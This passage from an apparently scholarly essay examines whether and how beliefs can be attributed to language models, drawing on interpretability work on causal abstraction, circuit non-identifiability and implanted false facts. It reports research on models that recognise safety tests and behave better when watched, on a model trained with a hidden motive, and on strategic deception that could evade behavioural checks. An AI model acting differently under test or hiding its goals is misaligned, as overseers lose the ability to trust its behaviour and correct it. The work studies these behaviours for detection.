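Anthropic uses these autoencoders to look for suspicions that a model doesn't voice. A model that realises it is in a safety test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of this awareness in 16% of runs of a coding test for destructive actions, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations.

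Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often, as one would expect if the model had become less suspicious. But the describer is itself a copy of Claude. If it could recover enough of the prompt from an activation, it might recognise the test on its own, and a more realistic prompt would make it less suspicious too. The researchers got more direct evidence by pushing the activations towards or away from a direction for being tested. The descriptions changed accordingly, so the describer was responding to something in the activations besides the prompt.

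It is still unclear what attitude the model has toward the content of these descriptions. A model could register that a text resembles a test question without concluding that anyone is testing it. In the rigged-tool case, deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but they based it on where the word appeared in the conversation, because the description itself didn't distinguish noticing from planning.

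Researchers don't always need to know whether the information came from the activation or the describer. Anthropic gave automated auditors a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without seeing the training data, the auditors identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. The describer started as a copy of the audited model, so it may already have contained information about the motive. An auditor can use the description either way, but someone recording what the model was thinking at a particular token needs the information to come from the activation.

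The evidence supports using the descriptions as hypotheses to check. Anthropic tries to corroborate what they suggest by independent methods before fully trusting it, and considers autoencoders too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring of a model in training. If the description suggesting that a model took its user for a Russian speaker had been wrong, the researchers would have searched the training data in vain. Approving a model for release because its descriptions never mentioned deception would have meant assuming that deception always appears in the descriptions when it is present, and neither reconstruction nor agreement with the text tests that assumption.

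## Ruling out rival descriptions of the same network

The autoencoder that started from false guesses reconstructed activations almost as well as the one that started from sensible guesses. Evidence gives little support to a description if it fits a rival description equally well. A researcher must rule out the rivals to show that one description is correct, and some philosophers have argued that this is impossible.

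### Rabbits and rocks

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The linguist might point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she also has to translate "the same as", and if she takes it to mean "part of the same animal as", the answers fit the second translation too. Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact about which was right. Dennett draws a similar conclusion about the two observers of Ella.

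Quine's linguist can observe only behaviour, but looking inside a system may not settle which description is right either. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple view of computation, almost any object runs almost any program. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we define A as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock has run the program. Searle said that, on this view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If a mapping like this is enough, we learn nothing about a network from the claim that it runs some algorithm.

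Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock matches only a single run of the program. A program also determines what would happen from other starting states and with other inputs, and nothing about the rock makes it respond in those ways. Chalmers further required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. For example, an object running a word processor must store the text separately from the cursor position, and changing either must have the effects that the program specifies.

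### When a network implements an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes this kind of requirement precise. Its main example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An algorithm could work out whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), then answer "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

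A causal abstraction consists of two maps. One, $\tau$, translates states of the network $L$ into states of the algorithm $H$. The other, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every allowed intervention $i$, they must satisfy

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In other words, if a researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result, she gets what the algorithm would have produced after the corresponding change.

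Most experiments use interchange interventions, another name for activation patching. Suppose that in the base run the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher takes whatever is supposed to carry $B_2$ from a source run in which the second pair did match, and copies it into the base run. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such predictions that come true. With $n$ possible inputs, it is

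$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output} = \text{algorithm's output}\big]$$

where the sum runs over every base input $b$ and source input $s$, and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this task. They found no set of neurons that carried $B_1$ or $B_2$, but the algorithm did fit once they had rotated the space of activations.

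### Many explanations of one small network

A perfect IIA would be stronger evidence if only one algorithm could achieve it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation meets the standards researchers set. They used networks small enough that they could check very large numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, so an explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them.

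They tried two search strategies. In "where-then-what", they enumerated the possible circuits, ran each as if it were a complete network, and kept the 85 that computed XOR with zero error. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In "what-then-where", they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could act as the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

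The 159 mappings are more worrying than the larger number of readings, because they also correctly predicted the results of interventions, while the readings only had to fit what the neurons do in ordinary runs.

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and listed every mapping that passed. Two of the successful formulas were

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lnot\big[(A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big]$$

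The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks for "both" and for "neither", and answers 1 if it finds neither of these. Both formulas had perfect IIA on the same two neurons, here called $p$ and $q$:

| Inputs | $p$ | $q$ | First formula: "at least one", "not both" | Second formula: "neither", "both" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | low | high | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
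| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | high | high | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | high | low | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Suppose that the base input is (0, 0) and a researcher copies in $p$ from a run on (0, 1), which changes $p$ from low to high. The output should be 1 under the first formula, because "at least one" becomes 1 while "not both" stays at 1. It should also be 1 under the second, because "neither" becomes 0 while "both" stays at 0. The formulas give the same output for every possible swap, because the second is the first with each label negated. No experiment could exclude one and keep the other, but they seem to be the same description in different words, like calling a light "on" or "not off".

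Other rival descriptions of this network are harder to rule out. Either of two neurons could correspond to $p$, so the formula doesn't have a unique location. One neuron in a zero-error circuit was most active for (0, 0), less active when one input was 1, and least active for (1, 1). It computes "not both" if we count activations above −0.003 as 1, but "neither" if we count only those above 0.321. In this case, a finer description is that the neuron's activity falls as the number of 1s in the input rises, and each gate is a rough summary of that pattern.

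The interventions ruled out all but four of the 56 formulas. The other two that passed are also mirror images of each other, with a redundant extra step. None of the four begins with "A but not B", as the natural formula "A but not B, or B but not A" does. Under that formula, if the researcher runs the network on (1, 0) and copies in the value of "A but not B" from a run on (0, 1), the output should drop to 0. But according to the table, (1, 0) and (0, 1) put $p$ and $q$ in the same states, so copying either neuron between those runs should change nothing.

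Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

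### Any algorithm for any network

Causal abstraction lets researchers re-describe a layer's activations, as Geiger did with a rotation, before looking for an algorithm's variables in them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if any reversible re-description is allowed, however complicated, every network that meets five assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

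Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions. First, the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are. Second, no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input. Third, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that lead to it. Fourth, the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Fifth, the network already solves the task. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable in practice, and prove that the second almost always holds for a randomly initialised transformer, the kind of network behind language models, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

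In the proof, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from them the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. When a researcher changes one of those values, the map can determine the algorithm's new answer and select activations that make the network output it, which means the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

This result is stronger than Putnam's because the match holds under interventions and for separate variables. The network therefore meets the kind of condition that Chalmers said a rock would have to meet to implement a computation. The result covers only interventions that copy values from runs on actual inputs, but researchers normally use those.

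Such a map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. On the task with two pairs, maps built from reversible neural networks gave near-perfect IIA in every layer for the algorithm that computes $B_1$ and $B_2$. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which would have seemed to show where the network stores these variables. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights. The maps did fail on one algorithm, which copies the first object. IIA stayed near 50% there, and Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too weak.

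The next test used Pythia, a family of open language models. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet the complex maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

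An IIA of 100% is therefore no evidence about what a network does unless the researcher also states what kind of map she allowed. Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes also applies here, even though this method intervenes on the network as well as reading it.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, although this would miss the variables that some small networks store in non-linear ways. If later layers read information mainly through weighted sums of activations, they can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. Linear maps succeed on trained models and fail on random ones, which supports this intuition, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn it into a principle.

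Some false explanations also satisfy the linearity requirement. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With one class of linear maps, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Makelov's work on dormant pathways had already shown how a single direction can mislead in this way.

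Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always identify the right one. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one circuit, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where choosing the simplest explanation leads to the wrong answer. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is "$A$ or $B$". A circuit that contains only $A$ always gives the right output, and so does one that contains only $B$. These two circuits are equally simple, and each is simpler than the true account, in which the network uses both nodes.

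Another intervention, setting $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1, settles this case. The network still outputs 1, because $B$ is intact, but the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$ in the same way. So some non-uniqueness comes from testing too little, and more experiments remove it.

An exact match can also seem wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the task with two pairs that computes whether the first pair matches ($B_1$) and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no component for whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), but one can recover $B_2$ from the other two values, since the second pair matches exactly when they are equal. Under this re-description, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares $B_1$ and $B_2$. However, to change $B_1$ and leave $B_2$ alone, a researcher has to replace the rule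 by which the circuit computes its answer, not just change a value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. A realist who wants an identifiable inner state for each belief needs to know where that state is.

### Trying new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence and grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour in cases that nobody used to construct it. If a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces because she compares $B_1$ with $B_2$, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If she fails, her inner state represented sameness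 only within a narrower range.

Some of the maps in Sutter's experiments fail this test. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names used for training and testing were different. A map that found the model's own variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names the model could handle. Geiger and colleagues cite more encouraging results from Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables and could then predict how a model would do on unusual versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unexpected currency.

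This is the most promising of the replies, because the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from some cases and apply it to others. The test may still fail to single out one algorithm, since two could both generalise to everything a researcher tries. Geiger and colleagues also tie good explanation to the aims and limits of whoever wants it, which fits Dennett's view better than Fodor's. A realist can accept the same test for a different reason, taking success on new inputs as evidence that the network itself uses the variable.

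### One mechanism or several

Some rival descriptions refer to the same mechanism, as the mirror-image XOR formulas did. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in real language models. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task in which the model should produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. For each model, they ran an automatic circuit search three times on each of five sets of tokens, which produced 75 circuits. Four of the sets came from different frequency bands in the training data.

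Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but they conclude that the search picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of interchangeable circuits, so the differences aren't evidence of separate mechanisms. Connections found only with one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and activations could be swapped between bands without changing the computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another, and the tests distinguished the two.

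They didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so there may still be finer specialisation. Their result also depended on removing every connection outside the circuit. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, which is more common, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern.

Other rival descriptions are not equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how researchers search for and evaluate circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found that alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.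 This slightly strengthens the case for attributing beliefs to models, since they tend to be confident about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Comparing the shapes of two circuits doesn't show whether they are interchangeable, so researchers have to test this.

### Whether success would be a miracle

A general argument might make this case-by-case work unnecessary. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the no-miracles argument, which reasons from the success of physics to the reality of electrons. They apply it twice, first to the network. It makes accurate predictions about cases it has never seen, which they argue would be miraculous unless its representations corresponded to things in the world. They conclude that the network contains what they call an ur-explanation, an ideal account of its behaviour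 in terms of the structures it has learned.

They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If that explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations meet Harding's conditions for representation under interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that researchers should be realists about features, and add that the ur-explanation is unique.

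The strength of the second step depends on how often wrong explanations pass the test. Suppose that exactly one of $N$ candidates is right and that they are equally likely beforehand. The right one always passes, and each wrong one passes with probability $f$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)f}$$

In the XOR network, four of 56 formulas passed. If one of the four was right, then three of the 55 wrong formulas passed, so $f = 3/55$, and passing raised a formula's probability from about 2% to 25%. Passing is therefore real evidence, but a formula that passes could easily be wrong. If we count mirror images as one explanation, two candidates remain and the probability is 50%. With unrestricted maps, every algorithm can pass, so $f = 1$ and passing doesn't change the probability.

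Ayonrinde and Jaburi can fairly reply that their test is harder, because they require predictions at every layer, and a formula that assigns gates to two neurons predicts nothing about the rest of the network. The results of Méloux and colleagues therefore don't show that two explanations could both pass. But a complete record of the network's arithmetic also predicts every activation, as does the same record in rotated coordinates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the record as an explanation because it isn't concise or illuminating, but that leaves open which shorter description is right. Neither the requirement to predict every layer nor the requirement to be concise and illuminating supports their claim that there is only one correct explanation.

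A realist therefore can't claim that only one explanation succeeds, but can still believe what the successful explanations have in common. All four XOR formulas imply that the network distinguishes (1, 1) from the other inputs, and (0, 0) from the other inputs, in computing its answer.

The first step has its own weakness when the network is a language model. The model's early success is at predicting text, so it would not be surprising if its representations corresponded to what people write rather than to the things they write about.

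### Different algorithms and different contents

Rival algorithms are a problem for an attribution of belief only if they give some state a different content, and often they don't. In both mirror-image formulas, $p$ is high when at least one input is 1 and low when neither is. If two neurons can each serve as $p$, the network has one content in two vehicles, like an address written in two notebooks. Likewise, two circuits might retrieve the Eiffel Tower's location through different components, and the model would represent the same thing either way.

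The neuron that could compute either "not both" or "neither" is a better candidate for rival contents. When one input is 1, its activation means "the inputs are not both 1" on one reading and "at least one input is 1" on the other. These are different propositions, though both are true. Whether the neuron's content is unsettled depends on what gives it content. Geiger and colleagues suggest that an intermediate state gets its content from its role in the algorithm, given what the inputs and outputs represent. If so, two equally good algorithms that give the state different roles also give it different contents. If training history determines content, it might favour one reading even though both algorithms fit the network as it is now. So a state has more than one possible content when rival algorithms give it different roles, content depends on those roles, and nothing outside the network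 determines which one is correct.

Even when the algorithm isn't in dispute, more than one account of what its values represent can fit the evidence. Suppose a model looks up one value for each landmark and prints it. The value might stand for where the landmark is, or for where people write that it is. If these agree for every input in the experiment, every interchange intervention has the same predicted effect under both readings, because it can only copy in a value from another of those inputs. The two readings will therefore have the same IIA for any network and any map. Unless the model has a separate direction for each, we can choose between them only by testing inputs on which they differ or by appealing to a theory of content.

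### Which algorithms are the real ones

Researchers who study grammar in language models disagree about how often such questions will have clear answers. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald hold that grammatical structures in both brains and language models are real patterns in Dennett's sense, even where they match no single mechanism. In a sympathetic commentary, the philosopher Raphaël Millière thought they undersold mechanistic interpretability. He expects it to test which algorithms the models learn. His *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) had already suggested that it could show in much finer detail whether and how models implement rules of syntax.

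Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that they share his excitement but are more sceptical that there will be clean answers "as to which algorithms are the real ones". They cite Sutter's result as a warning that a powerful enough method can find structure that isn't there. They also point out that nobody denies that people know grammar, even though no one would find a circuit in a human brain that exactly implements a grammatical rule.

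An older experiment shows how a test can distinguish between rival descriptions of a network. One can turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Will the dog bark?" But for "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while the second gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?" In 2018, McCoy and others found that networks of an older type had learned the first rule. Ahuja and others later used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the second.

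Millière's optimism is reasonable for rules like these, because researchers can test them on a sentence for which they give different answers. Futrell and Mahowald's caution is more apt when two algorithms give the same answers and differ only in the steps between, because the choice between them then depends on which maps and interventions researchers allow. Futrell and Mahowald also think that probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, since people believe many things they have never thought about. If they are right, being unable to decide between two algorithms need not cast doubt on an attribution of belief. Fodor requires an inner representation for any belief that helps to cause behaviour, so on his view it does cast doubt whenever only one of the algorithms includes a state with the right content.

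## Deciding when behaviour and mechanism disagree

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. She checks whether attributing this belief predicts the model's behaviour well, and whether she finds an inner state with the matching content. Interpretationists and representationalists agree when both results are positive or both are negative, but can disagree when only one is positive.

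| The attribution predicts | Matching state | Interpretationist | Representationalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Found | Belief | Belief, if the state plays the right causal role |
| Well | Not found | Belief, unless a simpler description predicts as well | No belief, or a state that nobody has found yet |
| Badly | Found | No belief | Belief only if something else is blocking the state's usual effects |
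| Badly | Not found | No belief | Probably no belief |

Failing to find a state is not the same as showing that there isn't one. Suppose that a matching state is as likely as not, and that the researcher's methods would find it 80% of the time if it existed and would never report one that didn't. If she finds nothing, the probability that it exists is still

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5}\approx 17\%$$

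Bad predictions are ambiguous too, because a belief predicts behaviour only in combination with a desire. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where knowing any two helps us guess the third. Someone who sends tourists the wrong way may still know where the tower is, and an interpreter can discover this by seeing her meet a friend there. So the third row contains a real disagreement only if no plausible set of desires would reconcile the attributed belief with the behaviour.

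### Good predictions without a matching state

Cappelen and Dever, who deny that finding a mechanism is enough to show what a model is thinking, also deny that it is necessary. Their main example is grammar. Linguists explain how people build sentences using complex rules that speakers can't observe themselves following. A speaker's brain might contain a "Chomsky module" that applies these rules whenever she talks. Or it might use the module only to check sentences that she usually makes by a shortcut, such as swapping words in a sentence she remembers. When her brain had capacity to spare, it would check these sentences with the module and change or drop any shortcut that broke the rules.

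Cappelen and Dever think this speaker is still following the rules, because the rules shaped her shortcuts and determine which of her sentences are mistakes. Yet a scientist recording her brain as she talked would find only the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever add that the checker doesn't have to be in her head. A linguist could correct her, or she could learn from a community whose shared practice follows the rules.

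Cappelen and Dever apply this to a model's reasoning. Given "If A, then B", "If B, then C" and "If C, then D", Claude concludes "If A, then D". A logician might get there by assuming A and then deriving B, C and D in turn. They say Claude may have reasoned its way to the answer even if nobody can find those steps in the network.

The example shows that a search limited to the moment of speaking can miss something important. It is less convincing as an argument about belief. Suppose a child has memorised 20 sums under a teacher's correction. The rules of arithmetic shaped her shortcuts and determine which of her answers are wrong, but she may have no idea how to do the 21st sum. Dennett and Fodor also distinguish following a rule from believing it. A representationalist can therefore accept what Cappelen and Dever say about grammar and still require an inner state for the belief that the Eiffel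 Tower is in Paris.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a more general reason for not requiring one. On the view he calls superficialism, whether someone believes something depends only on superficial facts about them, chiefly their dispositions to act, speak, reason and feel. What lies underneath matters only because it produces those dispositions. Two creatures that shared all of them would have the same beliefs, however different their insides were. This doesn't automatically favour language models, because Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised to learn that the tower is somewhere else, among the relevant facts, and nobody knows whether models have any.

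In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use mechanisms to grade what a model understands. A model has conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge if it connects different descriptions and pictures of it to a single feature. It has what they call state-of-the-world understanding if it also links that feature to others in line with the facts, for example to "in San Francisco". It has principled understanding if it has found a compact circuit that connects the facts and no longer relies on memorising them.

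Grokking illustrates the move beyond memorisation. For a long time, a network seems only to memorise its training examples, then it abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as we would expect if it were replacing a long list of memorised examples with something more general.

Adding hours on a 12-hour clock shows where this approach conflicts with a superficial one. There are only 144 sums, such as 9 + 5 = 2. One network could store all the answers while another computed $(a+b) \bmod 12$, and neither would make a mistake. Under Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, only the second would have principled understanding. A superficialist could distinguish the two only by some further disposition, such as how quickly each would learn to use a 24-hour clock. In practice there usually is a further difference, because language models are asked far more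 questions than they could store answers to. Mechanisms are then evidence of what a model would do in untested cases, which superficialists have as much reason as anyone to want.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a single model contains a patchwork of mechanisms, in which memorised passages, word statistics and rules of thumb still operate alongside more sophisticated circuits. They therefore ask which mechanism performs a given task, rather than how much the model understands overall. This makes the table's second row harder for a representationalist to apply. A model might complete a famous sentence about the Eiffel Tower from memory, but use a link between features to plan a visit. A search for one state behind both answers would fail, but it would be a mistake to deny the belief for that reason, because the second answer came from a state that could well be a belief. A representationalist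 would have good reason to deny the belief if every answer about the tower came from a separate memorised phrase.

### An inner state without stable behaviour

In the third row, a researcher has found a state that seems to have the right content, but the model doesn't reliably act on it. Friedman and Duede think she would be starting in the wrong place if she trusted the state over the behaviour. They borrow an argument that John Krakauer and other neuroscientists made in 2017, that nobody would work out from an ostrich feather that there is such a thing as flight. The neuroscientists also describe researchers who studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. The researchers didn't realise that prey produces a much narrower signal until they watched the fish catching prey. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would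 otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede argue that findings about language models are similarly hard to interpret without a wider view of behaviour. For example, a model writing a rhyming couplet may settle on "hat" as the last word while the alternative "cat" still influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model's state lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan and let it affect how they carry out their main one. The finding fits both readings, so Friedman and Duede would choose between them by observing how the model behaves when it has several goals and its circumstances change.

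Friedman and Duede say that the relevant environment for a language model is the conversation. Researchers can vary the training, the prompt, the tools available and what the model has already read. They describe a 2025 study by Geng and others in which models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated an issue or read about it, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful whether or not the models have beliefs, and that researchers could establish it without looking inside the models.

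They also want tests to be severe, which means that a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{belief}\mid\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{no belief}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{belief})}{\Pr(\text{no belief})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{belief})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{no belief})}$$

The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* gives an example of a test that isn't severe. An earlier study had used four behavioural measures to judge whether a model believed a false fact. A model given a system prompt that in effect told it to pretend scored 100% on all four. If pretending models always pass, a believing model can't be more likely to pass, so passing gives no reason to prefer belief to pretence.

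For some hypotheses, though, researchers may be unable to devise a severe behavioural test. Smith and colleagues point out that a model capable of strategically deceiving its developers would be extremely difficult to distinguish by its behaviour from a completely honest one. It could act honestly whenever it recognised a test. Varying the conversation helps only if the model fails to recognise some variation as a test. If researchers found an internal state that represented the conversation as a test, and suppressing that state changed the model's behaviour, they would have a kind of evidence that the conversations couldn't supply.

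This reply doesn't refute Friedman and Duede, who accept that mechanistic research can produce important results but object to giving it the largest role. Their own story about the fish ends with the discovery of a mechanism. But the reply does show that behavioural evidence shouldn't always take priority when it conflicts with mechanistic evidence. If a model has no reason to hide anything and still doesn't act on an internal state across many situations, the state probably isn't a belief by either standard. If the model may have such a reason, the state deserves more weight. An interpretationist can agree, because a deceptive model would still be disposed to act differently outside the tests.

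### Facts implanted by training

Implanted facts are a good test case because researchers know which belief they were trying to create. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were events from just before or after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The egregious ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. Under that law, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

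They compared a persuasive system prompt, an edit to the weights associated with particular facts (as in the Eiffel Tower experiment), and synthetic document finetuning. For the last method, they trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true. These documents totalled about 20 million tokens, and the team mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

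To test generality, they set tasks that depended on the fact only indirectly. A model that was supposed to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the fact, and had a second model argue with it for four turns.

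The edited models did badly throughout, so neither side has reason to say they hold the beliefs. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents used most of the facts in indirectly related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often gave the facts up, while the document-trained models mostly kept them, except for some egregious ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reasoning model, it changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

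They then looked inside the model with a standard truth probe, trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classed the false fact as true and the real fact as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained an adversarial probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. Among the false events implanted through documents, the adversarial probe missed all of those set after the training data ended and three of the five set before.

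| Method and kind of fact | Behaviour fits the fact | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, most facts | Until someone challenges it | Reads it as true | Reads it as false |
| Documents, recent events | Even under challenge | Reads it as true | Mostly reads it as true |
| Documents, subtle falsehoods | Mostly, even under challenge | Reads it as true | Reads it as false |
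| Documents, egregious falsehoods | In some tasks but not others | Less often reads it as true | Reads it as false |

The prompted models have an inner state without stable behaviour. An interpretationist should say that they are going along with the prompt, because that predicts both their ordinary answers and their retreat under challenge. A representationalist who relied on the standard probe would have to say that they believe the facts. More plausibly, the probe detects what is appropriate to say in the context, as Lampinen and colleagues' first probe may have done on "opposite day". But if a model can pass the probe while only going along with a prompt, passing it is also weak evidence that the document-trained models believe anything.

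For recent events implanted by documents, behaviour and both probes mostly agree, and this is the clearest case for belief by either standard. The behavioural evidence is better than in the study that the forum post criticised, because Slocum and colleagues also told an untrained model to pretend that a fact was true. That model did well on plain questions but badly when told to scrutinise its answers. The evidence for a representationalist is less complete, because these probes only read the activations. It would be stronger if pushing the activations towards "false" also changed the model's advice and estimates.

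The subtle falsehoods seem to divide the two sides. In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues say that an accurate probe suggests that the model's representations "know" the truth, and that a high error rate suggests genuine belief. On that reading, a model that defends the story about Roman concrete doesn't believe it. But they also warn in the paper that being able to distinguish implanted facts from real ones doesn't imply disbelief. One adversarial probe they examined relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text was, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. A person can often tell what she learned at school from something surprising she read this morning, and believe both. Representationalists require a belief to have the right content and role, but it can still be distinguishable from other beliefs, so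 they have little reason here to overrule the behaviour.

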